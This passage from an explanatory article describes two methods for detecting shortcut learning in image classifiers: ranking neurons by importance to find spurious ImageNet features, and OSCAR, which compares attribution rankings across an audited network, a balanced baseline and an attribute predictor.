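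The last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, too many to inspect for every class. For each class, the researchers therefore calculated

importance of a neuron = its average activation × its weight in the class score

where the average covers the training pictures that the network assigned to that class. They kept the five most important neurons for each of 232 ImageNet classes, or 1,160 in all. Five paid online workers then looked at each one. They saw the pictures that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of the relevant areas, and versions of the pictures altered to activate it more. They also saw a definition of the class, and had to say whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

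The majority judged 160 of the 1,160 neurons to be spurious, meaning that they responded to something other than the main object. They came from 93 classes. One neuron for "band aid", for example, responded to fingers. All five neurons were spurious for each of "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". The true number is probably higher, because the researchers examined only the five most important neurons per class, and the fourth and fifth were spurious more often than the first three.

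This method can work even if every image in the class contains the feature. If every picture of a duck contains water, a neuron that responds to water has a high average activation for the class, and its weight is positive if water helps to separate ducks from other classes. The workers can then recognise that water is not part of a duck. But the method requires the network to have a neuron that responds to water and not to ducks. The network can probably learn one from ImageNet, where water also appears in many other classes. If a feature occurred in only one class, the same neuron might respond to both the feature and the object.

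The neurons belong to one particular network, so Singla and Feizi checked whether other networks use the same features. For each neuron, they collected the 65 pictures of the class that activated it most and added noise to the areas it responded to. Without noise, an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on spurious areas such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on parts of the bird, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The researchers found similar patterns when the total amount of noise was about the same, which suggests that the water's larger area was not the only reason for the difference.

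In 34 of the 93 classes, adding noise to some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than adding noise to some feature of the object. However, the method can't find features that have no specific location in the image. The researchers give gender and race as examples of features that heatmaps may not reveal.

### Comparing the audited model with two others

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares models instead of classes. Its method, OSCAR, uses three networks: the one being audited, a baseline trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict a suspected attribute such as a person's sex. OSCAR divides every test picture into the same regions. For each network, it ranks the regions in each picture by their average attribution score, then uses each region's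 median rank across all the pictures to produce a single ranking.

OSCAR then measures whether the audited network and the attribute network favour the same regions for reasons that the baseline doesn't explain. If r_TA is the correlation between the rankings of the audited (T) and attribute (A) networks, and r_TB and r_AB are their correlations with the baseline (B), this partial correlation is

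(r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

The baseline helps with the problem Clark and colleagues found in attribution maps. A region that scores highly in all three networks just because it is conspicuous adds little to the partial correlation.

In one test, a network learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs that included only 50 conflict cases, 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. The partial correlation between this network and one that predicted gender was 0.96. With similarly unbalanced data, it was 0.91 for chest X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans, where the attribute was sex. As the researchers added conflict cases to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the photographs.

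Probes did not detect this change. A probe for gender on the hair network had an AUROC of 0.982 with 25 conflict cases of each kind and 0.972 with balanced data, even though the balanced network did much better on its worst group. The balanced network still encoded gender, although it relied on it less.

OSCAR also maps the regions that contribute most to the correlation. For the hair network, these were mainly in the lower part of the face. Reducing the influence of such regions raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while doing the same with randomly rearranged maps left it at about 21%. On the chest X-rays, where the cue seems to be spread over the whole image, ResNet-50 gained only four points and another network got slightly worse.

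Achara and colleagues stress that OSCAR doesn't need anyone to mark the shortcut in the images. This matters in medicine, where a network can predict a person's sex from a brain scan although doctors can't do so reliably. But someone must already suspect that the network uses sex, and must have labels for it. OSCAR can therefore confirm that a network relies on a suspected attribute and help find which parts of the image carry information about it.

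It also requires pictures aligned so that each region covers the same part of the face or body, and enough conflict cases to train the baseline. The researchers ran short of blond men even in a large collection of celebrity photographs, and had too few brain scans from the rarer groups to balance the data completely. If the attribute and the class are perfectly correlated in the available data, a balanced baseline is impossible, and a network trained to predict the attribute would learn from the same labels as the network being audited.
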